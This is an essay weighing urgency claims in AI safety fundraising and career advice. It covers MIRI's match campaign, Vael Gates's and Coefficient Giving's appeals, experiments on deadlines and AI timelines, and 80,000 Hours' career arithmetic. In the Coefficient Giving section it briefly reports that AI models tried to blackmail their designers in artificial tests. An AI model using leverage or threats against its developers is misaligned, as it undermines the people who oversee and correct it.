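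Supporters may be less careful than the organizations they raise money for. A MIRI supporter warned in a fundraiser on the organization's Every.org giving page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, that superintelligence could cause human extinction "within the next decade", and attributed the warning to the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. MIRI's own appeal contains no such date. The fundraiser had raised nothing, though perhaps hardly anyone saw it.

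### Three reasons to hurry

Appeals often give three reasons for urgency without distinguishing them: AI may arrive soon, a political opening may close, and the organization may run out of cash. A donor can separate them by asking what would remove each one. News that AGI was 20 years away would remove the first, but a legislature could still be about to vote and the organization could still be short of cash. A large gift would solve only the cash problem.

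MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to begin 2026 with $10 million in reserve. Its middle estimate for the 2026 budget was $8 million, so it could have continued for about 15 months without raising anything. It set its fundraiser's goal at $6 million because its policy is to keep two years' expenses on hand, which lets it hire people and start long projects with some confidence.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund set the giving deadline by offering to pay up to $1.6 million only if donors gave the same amount by December 31. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, 71% of it on or after December 25, including $582,427 on the last day. Americans often give at the end of the year for tax reasons, so the late rush doesn't show how much the match achieved.

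In January, after the match had ended, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together they gave about seven times as much as all the December donors. MIRI then described its finances as very strong for the next few years. It no longer had a cash problem, although nothing had made superintelligence less dangerous or further away.

Even a well-funded field would have some use for donation deadlines. Lightcone Commons explains that investors like to be first into a good company, because they get more of it for their money, whereas donors like to be last. If one donor pays for a project that several want, the others can keep their money for causes that only they care about, so each may wait for the rest. A matching offer that expires gives donors a reason to act sooner, whatever they believe about AI, because their gifts won't be matched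 if they wait too long.

Political events can also create urgency in appeals unrelated to AI. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes an appeal from Balsa Research, a small group that wants to reform the Jones Act, a century-old law that restricts shipping between US ports to American ships. In March 2026 the government suspended the law for petroleum products because of the war with Iran, and the waiver runs until February 2027 unless the government extends it. Balsa asked for $650,000, partly to study what foreign tankers did during the waiver while the data were fresh and people were paying attention. Balsa describes a window for reform much as the AI appeals do, though its donors can look up when the waiver ends. Talk of a window is therefore not in itself a sign of short AI timelines.

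Donors who expect AI to disappoint can also have a reason to hurry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value or revenue within two years, since many of the field's donors have much of their wealth in AI. One person consulted thought the chance was "not that low". Donors who agree would have a reason to sell their shares and give soon, before the price falls. Another commenter suggested that money for AI safety would be worth much less after a crash anyway. Some activists want to raise money before a crash so that they can step up their campaigns against AI companies while the companies are weak.

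Todd's January 2025 appeal was about the funding gap left by Good Ventures. In a comment on *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a reader reported selling $200,000 more of OpenAI shares than planned in order to "donate rapidly". This is only one reader, who may already have expected AGI soon, but the argument that prompted the sale was about which other donors were giving.

By late 2026 some fundraisers were making nearly the reverse argument. EA Funds, which pools donations, was launching a fund for projects on transformative AI with about $1 million. It expected a lot of philanthropic money to arrive and too few organizations to be ready for it. That is a reason to help found new organizations now, but it may make giving to an established charity less urgent, because richer donors could soon fund it.

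### "Weeks, not months"

The most urgent of the ten appeals is Vael Gates's post of November 25, 2026. Gates thinks that the window for slowing down AI is "likely short" and that grassroots groups have received far too little money compared with other parts of AI safety. Gates also thinks more money would be useful "in terms of weeks, not months", which refers to how soon the groups need the money and is not a forecast about AI.

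Gates argues that groups short of money become timid and pass up ambitious plans. Gates also points out that it takes time to move money, more time to turn it into results, and that grassroots work is slow in any case. Whether this makes a few weeks important depends on how long the window is. Suppose that a group needs 12 months to turn a gift into real pressure on legislators:

| The window closes in | Months of pressure from a gift today | From a gift in three months |
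|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0 | 0 |
| 18 months | 6 | 3 |
| 10 years | 108 | 105 |

With an 18-month window, a three-month delay loses half the benefit. With a ten-year window it loses less than 3%, and with a ten-month window both gifts come too late. Gates's advice therefore works best if the window is a little longer than the campaign needs. "Likely short" is too vague for a donor to know whether that is the case.

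A donor who thinks AGI is very close may also doubt that a mass movement is the right thing to fund. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the head of PauseAI UK took hope from the British campaign against slavery, which changed people's minds quickly. But the ban on the slave trade came 20 years after the abolition committee was founded in 1787, and full abolition took about three decades more. Transformer notes that this would be too slow for people who think AGI is imminent.

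Humans in Control, which Gates founded in January 2026, is working toward a 2028 election, almost two years after the post. It could use money early to find and train organizers, but a gift in January would probably help the campaign nearly as much as one in December.

The argument about cash is more convincing. Most Anthropic employees can't sell many of their shares until spring 2027, and Lightcone Commons puts the average wait for a decision on a grant application at six months or more. A group with salaries to pay in January can't rely on either source. But donors from the AI industry seem likely to avoid the more confrontational groups. If they do, those groups will still be short of money well after the spring, and will need reliable income more than quick donations.

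In the post, Gates discloses an interest, mentioning earlier full-time work in grassroots advocacy and the founding of Humans in Control, whose leadership Gates handed over in August. Gates also warns that the groups wrote most of their own descriptions, that nobody had independently verified the claims, and that many of the views are "lightly held". A donor can test the urgency by asking each group what it would do with $50,000 in January that it could not do in April. The risk of losing an organizer who is about to accept another job would be a good answer, but a general wish to grow would not.

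### The "narrow window"

In an October 2025 appeal to large donors, Coefficient Giving argued that recent developments had left "a narrow window of opportunity" for philanthropy to have an unusually large effect. GPT-5 had reached the level that OpenAI classed as a "High" risk for biological and chemical misuse, and other models had tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests.

Coefficient Giving also cited a survey in which forecasters and subject experts estimated that if AI matched top virologists on certain laboratory problems, the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would be five times higher by 2028. Leading models reached some of those abilities within months. This is the appeal's most specific reason to worry about the next few years. It does not depend on AGI, because a system can help someone make a virus without being able to do most intellectual work.

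The appeal then gives four reasons why outside donors could do so much good. Good Ventures passes up some excellent grants. Policy groups need a variety of funders, since a conservative group, for example, gains credibility from conservative money. Other donors can correct the mistakes of Coefficient Giving, which admits it was slow to expand its funding of technical safety research. Finally, the field has too little money.

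All four could remain true for decades, so they don't explain why the window is narrow. Coefficient Giving adds that donors have many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past, because there are more researchers, better tools and more political interest. That is a good argument for giving more in 2025 than in 2020, but it leaves open whether 2030 will be better still.

The appeal doesn't estimate how good grants will be in later years, which a donor needs to know to choose between giving now and waiting. Coefficient Giving estimates that the grants it can recommend to outside donors do 2–5 times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grants, the ones it would make with a little more money. A donor who invests a dollar at 7% for five years will have $1.40. If the multiple today is three, waiting is better only if grants in 2030 are still at least 2.1 times as good as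 today's marginal ones.

A donor who waits also risks giving after smarter-than-human AI arrives. The appeal mentions that many experts expect it "in the next decade", but gives no probability. If the chance were 50%, spread evenly over the ten years, a donor who waited five years would have a 75% chance of giving before it arrived. Even if a gift after its arrival were worthless, waiting would still be better as long as grants in 2030 were at least 2.9 times as good as immediate ones.

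A forecast of "the next decade" strengthens the case for giving now but doesn't settle it, because the donor also needs to know how quickly the best opportunities will disappear. They might disappear quite fast if AI companies' employees give away billions of dollars, since that money would begin to fill the funding gaps that Coefficient Giving describes.

### Campaigning without a date

In April 2025 Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, argued that campaigners should mostly stop debating timelines. In Elmore's view, people had known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe was too high and too close, and should have been working on solutions since then. Elmore thinks a halt is the right request whether AI moves faster or slower than expected, and that any plan that has to change with each new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing.

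Elmore had watched people abandon promising projects that would not reach full strength until 2029, then spend months looking for something quicker that turned out to be worse. They seemed to believe that work finished after their median date for AGI would be worthless, but a median leaves a 50% chance that AGI comes later. If a project would do ten units of good in 2029, and there is a 40% chance that AGI has not arrived by then, its expected value is four units. A rushed substitute that does three units of good in 2027 is worth less, even if it is certain to finish in time.

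This fits the appeals from MIRI and ControlAI fairly well, since a treaty against superintelligence would be useful over a wide range of dates. But Elmore's argument still relies on a rough timeline, because "too close" is a claim about time. It doesn't matter to the argument whether the dangerous systems arrive in 2028 or 2031, but the case for halting development this year would be much weaker if everyone knew that they were 20 years away.

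One commenter agreed that people plan too much around a single median year, but thought better forecasts were still very useful. Most people, including many who will make important decisions about AI, do not expect anything dramatic within the decade, and the commenter believed careful forecasts had already made some governments pay attention. Elmore replied that timelines were a poor way to persuade the public or the powerful, because they cause panic and lead people to quibble over the forecast instead of facing the evidence.

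The commenter answered that timelines only sometimes cause panic. A specific forecast can shake people out of a vague feeling that disaster is inevitable. It can also be reassuring, since the published models sometimes give later dates than people hear from AI companies or at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area. Elmore and the commenter disagreed about how people react to a date, which experiments can measure.

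## Do deadlines and urgency raise giving and volunteering?

Most experiments on urgency in fundraising vary the *giving deadline*, the date by which a donor must act, for instance to have a gift matched. The critics' charge is about the *predicted date*, the year in which an organization expects AGI. The two can be unrelated, since a charity can ask for gifts by Friday whether it expects AGI in 2029 or 2060. In experiments, short giving deadlines have done little to raise donations. Only one experiment seems to have varied the stated date of AI's arrival, and the nearer dates worried people no more than the distant one.

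### Putting off, forgetting and avoiding the question

People put off giving because the effort comes now, while the good it does seems able to wait. They expect to be more willing tomorrow, and when tomorrow comes they expect the same of the next day. A deadline stops this because they can't delay past the last day. If procrastination is the main thing holding donors back, gifts should cluster just before the deadline.

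A donor may also take a short deadline as a sign that the money matters more, because an appeal that closes in three days looks more pressing than one that stays open for a month. But a short deadline only adds pressure for people who don't want charities to ask them at all. Damgaard and Gravert's *Now or never! The effect of deadlines on charitable giving* (2014) cites a study in which shoppers left a supermarket by a less convenient door to avoid a collector.

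Forgetting has less obvious effects. The economist Dmitry Taubinsky modeled it in his doctoral dissertation, *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2014). In the model, a person learns of a task and can do it on any day up to the deadline, but only if it comes to mind that day. Reminders make the task more likely to come to mind. So does having thought about it the day before, so a forgotten task tends to stay forgotten. When the task comes to mind, the person compares doing it now with waiting for a more convenient day. *Sophisticated* people know how likely they are to forget, while *naive* people assume they will remember every day.

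A simplified example shows why allowing more time can reduce donations. Suppose a donor gets 10 units of satisfaction from giving to a charity. The effort of giving subtracts 2 units on a quiet day and 8 on a busy one, and half of all days are busy. The donor remembers the appeal on the day it arrives, but has only a 10% chance of remembering it on any later day.

If the deadline is that same day, the donor gives even when busy, because 10 − 8 = 2 is better than nothing. If the deadline is the next day, a busy naive donor compares those 2 units with what tomorrow seems to offer, 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, and waits. By then the donor will probably have forgotten, so the chance of a gift falls from 100% to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%. A sophisticated donor values waiting at only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and gives at once. For the naive donor, still longer deadlines help again, because they leave more days on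 which to remember:

| Deadline | Chance that the naive donor gives |
|---|---|
| Same day | 100% |
| 2 days | 55% |
| 7 days | 65% |
| 30 days | 89% |
| None | 100%, eventually |

Taubinsky calls this pattern U-shaped. It depends on memory fading at first but never disappearing. If people were equally likely to remember every day, extra time would never make a gift less likely. If their chance of remembering fell to zero, extra time might only make a gift less likely. A reminder on the last day would raise every figure in the table to 100%.

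Taubinsky tested the effect of reminders on 403 people, most of them Harvard undergraduates, who could earn a $10 gift card by filling in a questionnaire. Without reminders, 59% of those given two days finished, compared with 42% of those given 21 days. Reminders on the last two days raised completion by 15 percentage points under the short deadline and by 31 under the long one, which left the two groups about equal. Forgetting therefore seems to explain most of the lower completion rate under the longer deadline. But these people had already signed up, and were earning money for themselves, unlike someone who opens a charity's e-mail.

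### Short deadlines and reminders in Denmark

In 2013 Damgaard and Gravert asked about 62,000 past donors to DanChurchAid, a large Danish charity, to help hungry children. To make the deadlines real, the researchers used their own funds to add 10 kroner (about $2) for each person who gave in time after an e-mail and 5 kroner for each who did so after a text message.

| Message | Deadline | People asked | Donors | Share who gave |
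|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | 3 days | 8,732 | 31 | 0.36% |
| E-mail | 10 days | 8,704 | 30 | 0.34% |
| E-mail | 10 days, plus a reminder | 8,721 | 46 | 0.53% |
| E-mail | 34 days | 2,900 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Text | Midnight the next day | 14,871 | 583 | 3.9% |
| Text | 3 days | 14,882 | 583 | 3.9% |
| Text | 34 days | 3,302 | 115 | 3.5% |

The length of the deadline made no detectable difference to how many people gave. The e-mail comparison is weak because only nine people gave under the long deadline. The text messages are a better test, and their 95% confidence interval for the effect of short deadlines runs from about 7% fewer givers to about 32% more. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a 10% rise, which a fundraiser would gladly accept.

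The timing of the gifts suggests that procrastination was not the main obstacle to giving. Most donors gave within two or three days, whatever their deadline. Among those who had 34 days to answer the text message, only 11% gave after the first three days, and nobody gave in the last two weeks. Damgaard and Gravert call this "now or never". They ran the campaign in late spring to avoid Christmas and the end of the tax year, which make the late rush in MIRI's December fundraiser hard to interpret.

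The Danish university's press office published the results under the headline *Longer deadlines make people donate more money*. People with 34 days to answer the e-mail gave an average of 417 kroner, compared with 169 for those with three days. Damgaard suggested that people who feel hurried agree to give but give smaller amounts. The difference was statistically significant, but it depends on nine donors.

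The reminder raised the number of e-mail donors by about half, from 30 to 46. The evidence for this increase is moderate, because the p-value was 0.04 on a one-sided test, which considers only whether the reminder helped. The reminder also made people 75% more likely to leave the mailing list, so the charity lost roughly 140 extra subscribers while gaining 16 extra donors. Short deadlines also increased unsubscribing in the text messages, from 1.5% under the long deadline to about 3%. The length of the deadline made no difference to unsubscribing in the e-mails.

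Damgaard and Gravert (2016), in *The hidden costs of nudging*, estimated that for a person who did not give, the annoyance or guilt from each reminder was equivalent to losing $2.35. After subtracting the later gifts lost when people unsubscribed, they found that the reminder earned the charity only about $0.18 per person. In a further experiment with 43,000 past donors, they told some people to expect just one e-mail in the next three months and told others that the charity wrote about once a month. The first group unsubscribed less and gave as often as the second.

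A charity that compares only how much two appeals raise immediately will therefore overrate the pushier one. Critics think organizations drift toward whatever raises money. This could happen even if urgency loses money in the long run, because the gifts arrive right away and the loss is spread over years.

### Giving time in New Zealand

The nearest experiment on giving time asked for only five minutes. In *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) wrote to 3,276 New Zealanders, chosen at random from the electoral roll, and asked them to complete an online survey. For each completed survey, the researchers would give $10 to World Vision or the Salvation Army, whichever the person preferred.

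| Deadline | Letters delivered | Replies | Response rate | Replies in the first three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,063 | 70 | 6.59% | 34 |
| One month | 1,066 | 59 | 5.53% | 21 |
| None | 1,070 | 89 | 8.32% | 41 |

The only clear difference is between no deadline and one month. A simple comparison of the other percentages gives p-values of about 0.13 for no deadline against one week and 0.3 for one week against one month, so either difference could be due to chance. All the differences appear clear in the paper's own regression, but it estimates the margins of error from only three mail-outs, which is too few to be reliable.

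The response rates have the U shape that Taubinsky's model predicts, but the timing of the replies doesn't fit the model. In the model, people without a deadline respond more often than people with a long one because they eventually remember. In New Zealand, only three replies came after more than a month, and nearly half of the replies from the no-deadline group came in the first three days. An earlier version of the paper, Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2017), offers a better explanation, which is that a short deadline and no deadline both make a request seem urgent, while a one-month deadline gives people permission to put it off. If so, a request with no deadline may work about as well as one with a short deadline.

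Results are different when people do a task for their own benefit. Knowles and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir offered students $5 to return a long questionnaire. Of the students given five days, 60% returned it, compared with 42% of those given three weeks and 25% of those given no deadline. The 25% figure is hard to interpret because Tversky and Shafir did not explain how long they waited before they stopped counting. Still, other researchers have found that people are more likely to use a gift voucher if it expires sooner. A deadline helps people who already want a reward get around to claiming it, but it may do nothing to get a response from people who are unsure about helping a charity.

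Another of Taubinsky's experiments resembles regular volunteering with a campaign group more closely than the five-minute survey does. In it, 180 people could earn $1 a day for three weeks by filling in a very short survey each day. They expected to complete nearly all seven surveys each week. In the third week, people who had kept going without a break completed 5.2 on average, while those who had been unable to take part in the second week completed 2.3. Daily reminders raised the average for people who had missed the second week to 4.4. A group that calls on its volunteers only in emergencies may find that many have lost the habit of helping.

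### Matching offers and urgent wording

Matching offers were the most common source of giving deadlines in the AI safety appeals, and the evidence on them is mixed. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving*, Karlan and List wrote to more than 50,000 past donors of a nonprofit and found that a match increased both the share who gave and the money raised per letter. Matching each dollar with two or three dollars worked no better than matching it with one. Rondeau and List (2008) found that contributions rose when a charity announced a challenge gift, a large donation that doesn't depend on other people's gifts, but not when it offered a match.

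*Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011) tested donation matching on nearly 20,000 past donors and found only weak evidence that it worked. Across the whole sample, the match increased giving only after its deadline had passed. Active donors tended to respond well, but lapsed donors did not, so an average over everyone can hide an effect on the people a charity relies on most.

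Knowles and colleagues also tested urgent wording. Some of their letters told donors that "now is the time to give", and others urged them to join the fight now. They found that neither line raised donations. It also made no difference whether the match ended in October or December, though both dates were at least a month away and may have felt equally distant. Both lines are very mild forms of urgency, and neither gives a reason why now is the time. MIRI's "especially important window of opportunity" is a little stronger because it comes with an argument about AI.

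### What a predicted date could do

These results transfer only partly to predicted dates. A giving deadline takes away the option of giving later. A forecast of AGI by the end of 2029 leaves a donor in December 2026 about 156 weeks to act, and waiting a week uses up 0.6% of them. With a forecast of 2040, a week is about 0.14% of the time. Neither is much of a reason to give this week rather than next, so a predicted date does little to stop people from procrastinating or forgetting.

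A forecast that AGI may arrive by 2029, however, can change a donor's opinion of how much a gift matters, because it is a claim about the problem itself. A donor who believes it may give more, or give to AI safety instead of to a museum. A short giving deadline affects that opinion only indirectly, and many donors know that charities choose such deadlines for convenience. Short AI timelines could therefore raise money even though short deadlines mostly don't. They could also fail in ways that a deadline can't, because people may not believe the forecast or may conclude that it is too late to help.

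To find out, a researcher has to vary the predicted date and keep everything else the same, including any giving deadline.

### Telling people when AI will arrive

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a closely related experiment in March 2024. They randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten many kinds of jobs, from software engineering to nursing. Each of these groups was given a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about job loss, and answered questions about policies such as retraining programs and a universal basic income.

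According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs. Reading any of the three texts did increase concern about unemployment, but neither the texts nor shorter timelines increased support for any of the policies. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about job loss than the group without a timeline. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. The result may also be due to chance, since one group can pass a significance test and another narrowly miss it even when the two barely differ.

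In the experiment, people who read that AI might take their jobs within two years showed little sign of being panicked or roused. The result supports neither Holly Elmore nor the commenter in their dispute over which of these effects near dates have.

People may also have already expected AGI soon. The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the median US adult expected AGI in two years and superintelligence in five. A date of 2026 would not surprise someone who already thinks so, but it may surprise a reader who has never thought about it, or a wealthy donor whose advisers have always said that AGI is decades away.

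The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of the critics' charge. It was about losing a job, while most AI safety appeals are about catastrophe. Its participants were ordinary adults, few of whom were likely to be on an AI safety group's mailing list. With about 610 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about eight percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question. The Danish reminder persuaded an extra 0.2% of recipients to donate, which increased the number of donors by half. An effect of that size would be valuable to a fundraiser but too small for this survey to detect.

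People's concern about AI can change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk on whether advanced AI threatens human survival. The audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it, and people who had known least about the subject changed their minds most. But the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and the survey did not compare near dates with distant ones. The result is consistent with the possibility that an hour of argument changes people's views more than a sentence predicting the year advanced AI will arrive.

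### From worry to gifts

Even a good measure of worry might not predict donations well. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations, which lasted about seven minutes, raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. They also raised donations to the organization behind the petition, but only by £0.08 a person.

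The conversations that changed people's opinions most did not get the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few versions to compare, the true correlation could still be fairly strong. The pattern for factual information is clearer. In the second study, conversations full of facts about the issue were among the best at raising support for the petition but produced the fewest extra signatures.

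Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The critics could therefore still be right despite Menon and Zhang's result. A near date might not worry the general public but could still push existing supporters, who are the people who receive appeals, to give. However, none of the eight strategies relied on a near date. One tried to make people imagine how they would regret doing nothing, another had them plan when and how they would act, and all eight raised signing by 16 to 24 points. Signing a petition is also much easier than making a large gift, and the researchers had paid people to take part in the conversation.

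No published experiment appears to have varied the predicted date of AGI and then measured gifts or hours of volunteering. An AI safety group could run one by sending half of its mailing list an appeal that cites a real forecast of about 2030, sending the other half the same appeal with a real forecast of about 2040, and tracking gifts and unsubscriptions for a year. But if 0.4% of people respond, as in the Danish e-mails, and the nearer date raises this to 0.5%, the group would need about 70,000 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would mean roughly 630 donors across both halves, compared with about 350 in MIRI's 2025 fundraiser.

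Smaller groups have even less evidence. If an appeal to both halves of a list brings in 50 donors in total, and the near date attracts a quarter more donors on average than the distant date, the distant date will still bring in more donors about one time in five. The sums raised depend even more on luck, because one large gift can outweigh all the others. A director who compares two appeals and keeps the more successful one could easily overestimate or underestimate the effect of a near date.

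## Urgency in career advice and recruitment

A mistaken forecast can harm a recruit much more than a donor. Someone who gives $500 too early loses $500, but a student who leaves a doctorate may lose several years of work. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours, named for the length of a typical career (2,000 hours a year for 40 years), has explained in unusual detail how short timelines affect what it asks people to do.

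In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that its new work would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives two main reasons for urgency: AGI by 2030 was "plausible", though "far from guaranteed", and people had a chance to influence it "before laws and norms are set in place". 80,000 Hours did not specify what probability it meant by "plausible", which can cover a wide range.

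The organization had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so its output changed more than its opinions. It kept its old articles on other problems online but planned to publish hardly anything new on them, and it made its job board more selective about jobs outside AI. It described the plan as "taking a bet" that might not succeed.

The decisions of 80,000 Hours affect many people. In a September 2025 review, the organization reported that it had more than 560,000 newsletter subscribers at the end of 2024 (80,000 Hours, 2025). In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 59% said it was an important factor in getting them involved in the movement.

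### Growth that cannot last

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, made the main argument for urgency in spring 2025. AI improves largely because companies use more computing power and find algorithms that get more out of it. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* estimates that the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms add a threefold gain. Together, these multiply "effective" computing power by 12 every year.

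Neither computing power nor the number of AI researchers can grow this fast for long. Todd expected a company to train a model for about $10 billion by 2028, which Google, Microsoft or Meta could pay for out of a year's profits. Another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the one after that would cost trillions. At the rate of chip sales in early 2025, AI chips would use more than 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need more than 40%. Researchers are also scarce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and the whole field can't keep growing tenfold every four years.

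Todd therefore expected growth to slow between about 2028 and 2032, unless AI was good enough by then to pay for its own expansion or do the research itself. In his simplified picture, either AGI arrives by around 2030 or progress slows a great deal.

This makes the next few years urgent without predicting that AGI will arrive in any of them. Suppose AGI, if it has not arrived yet, has a 12% chance of arriving in each of the next five years, while growth is fast, and a 3% chance in each year after that. It then has a 47% chance of arriving in the first five years and only a 7% chance of arriving in the following five. If growth never slowed and the yearly chance stayed at 12%, the chance for the second five years would be 25%, and people would have less reason to hurry.

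But the coming slowdown affects only how the probability is divided between early and late years. If the yearly chance of AGI were 2% for five years and 0.5% for the next five, AGI would be about four times as likely to arrive in the first period as in the second, but the chance of its arriving in the first would still be under 10%. Todd needed a second argument to show that the probability was high, and he based it on test results. On one set of software tasks, AI could do tasks in 2020 that take a person a few seconds, and by 2024 it could do tasks that take a person almost an hour. If the trend continued, by 2028 it would manage tasks that take a person several weeks.

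Todd also gave what he considered the best case against this. AI might keep improving at well-defined tasks but remain bad at long, messy work, because nobody can quickly check the answers and use them for training. He treated the two outcomes as about equally likely, but said his probability for the first varied between 30% and 80% depending on the day. A year later, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), an episode of the organization's podcast, the host found some of the recent evidence less decisive than it looks. He counted the gap between well-defined and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

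### Which future to plan for

In May 2026 Todd published a rewritten career guide, also called *80,000 Hours*. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that month, he described three scenarios. In the first, the staff of the leading AI companies are right, AI automates AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows by about 2030, perhaps as early as 2028. In the second, bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, more computing power becomes too expensive and progress stalls, perhaps for several decades.

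Some people argue that everyone should plan for the first scenario, because few others will be prepared and each person's work will count for more. Todd pointed out that someone starting college in 2026 might not even graduate before AGI arrived in 2029, but might do 10 or 100 times as much good after ten years of working their way up in government. He therefore thought that young people should generally plan for the second scenario, while people with established careers could concentrate on the first. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him, said that "not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline".

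A recruiter who cited short AI timelines only to fill jobs quickly would tell students to start now, which this advice does not do. The advice to experienced people is more hurried, however. In 2025, 80,000 Hours suggested that people over about 25 spend 20–200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, and then start applying for jobs.

Short timelines also changed how Todd weighs the factors in a career decision. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he said that "career capital", meaning skills, connections and credentials, now matters somewhat less, as does trying out jobs to see which fits. The benefits of both take time to arrive, and he now plans over something like 5 or 10 years instead of 40. He still recommended some training. He said a year of training that made someone 20% more productive would make up for the lost work in four or five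 years, so even a person with a five-year horizon should take it.

The arithmetic is slightly less favorable than that. The table counts one unit for each year of work without training, and assumes that a person does no useful work during the year of training:

| Years available | No training | One year of training, then 20% more productive | One year of training, then 30% more productive |
|---|---|---|---|
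| 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 11.7 |

A 20% improvement takes six years to break even, counting the year of training, so it falls a little short over five. A 30% improvement, the figure 80,000 Hours had used in 2025, breaks even in a little over four years. Todd thought many people could gain more than 20%, for example by retraining in machine learning. The table also shows that the answer depends heavily on the forecast, since neither improvement makes up for the year of training if only three years are left.

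According to SuperDataScience, Todd's book warns that people can waste their careers by preparing for too long or by acting too early.

### "You can probably return"

A probability that is 30% one day and 80% another is a poor basis for quitting a job, but recruiters use an argument that can work at either number. If AGI comes soon, the recruit will have helped at a crucial moment, and if it doesn't, they can return to their old career. 80,000 Hours advised undecided readers to consider working on AI for the next five years, because "you can probably return to your previous path if needed". In the 80,000 Hours interview of 2026, Todd attributed a bolder version to other people, who say you should act as if the shortest scenario were true because, if it isn't, "you probably haven't burned too many bridges".

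Whether this works depends on what going back costs. Suppose that switching now gains 10 units of good if AGI comes within five years and loses 3 if it does not. With a probability *p* that AGI comes in time, switching is worthwhile when 10*p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 3/13, or 23%. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. Here are some invented cases:

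| Person | Gain if AGI comes within five years | Loss if it does not | Switching pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent graduate with no settled career | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Doctoral student who can take a leave of absence | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| The case above | 10 | 3 | 23% |
| Doctoral student who has to give up the place | 10 | 6 | 38% |
| Mid-career official who cannot get the post back | 10 | 12 | 55% |

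Anyone in the first three rows should switch even at the bottom of Todd's range. The student who would have to give up the doctorate should stay at 30% and switch at 50%. The official should switch only on Todd's more confident forecasts. If the official's experience doubled the gain to 20, the threshold would fall to 38%, but the decision would still depend on the forecast.

This affects how tempted recruiters are to exaggerate. A recruiter who believes there is a 30% chance of AGI within five years can persuade the graduate with that number, but would need a higher one to persuade the official. If the higher number is wrong, the official has the most to lose, while the recruiter loses very little. Critics looking for exaggeration in career advice would do better to examine private conversations with senior people than articles for students.

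The gain of 10 also depends on the person finding useful work. Todd admits that many of these jobs are very competitive. If the person in the third row had a one-in-four chance of finding a suitable role, and gained nothing without one, the expected gain would fall to 2.5 and the threshold would rise to 55%. People can avoid most of this risk by applying before they resign. Even someone who gets a job adds only the difference between their work and that of the person the employer would otherwise have hired.

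On the other hand, the loss may be smaller than it looks. 80,000 Hours argues that AI will matter a great deal even without AGI, and that many jobs in the field either pay well or lead to others that do. An engineer who spends five years learning about AI may end up better off than before. 80,000 Hours also suggests that people reassess after a year or two, which limits the loss if they do it. But it warns that the field is polarized and that thinking about catastrophe every day can be overwhelming. Someone who leaves exhausted after five years is in some ways worse off than when they started.

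Todd supports switching early with an example from around 2016, when he published a small call to action on AI that pointed to the founding of OpenAI and AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. AGI did not arrive in the following five years, but people who took the advice are now often senior figures in nonprofits, safety research teams or governments. This suggests that an early switch can be worthwhile even if AGI is late, but the evidence is selective because it leaves out anyone who tried to switch and failed. Todd himself continued to build the effective altruism movement and says he almost wishes he had followed his own advice.

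### Losing a neutral adviser

When 80,000 Hours (2025) announced the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter found the new direction convincing but was "deeply saddened" to lose the old organization. The commenter wanted the work on AGI to have a separate name, so that the existing brand, with 13 years of trust behind it, could still be used to help people choose among causes. They also argued that short timelines were no reason to neglect nuclear war or pandemics, and that if AI was about to transform the world, experts on those dangers needed to do their best work immediately, whatever they thought of the forecast.

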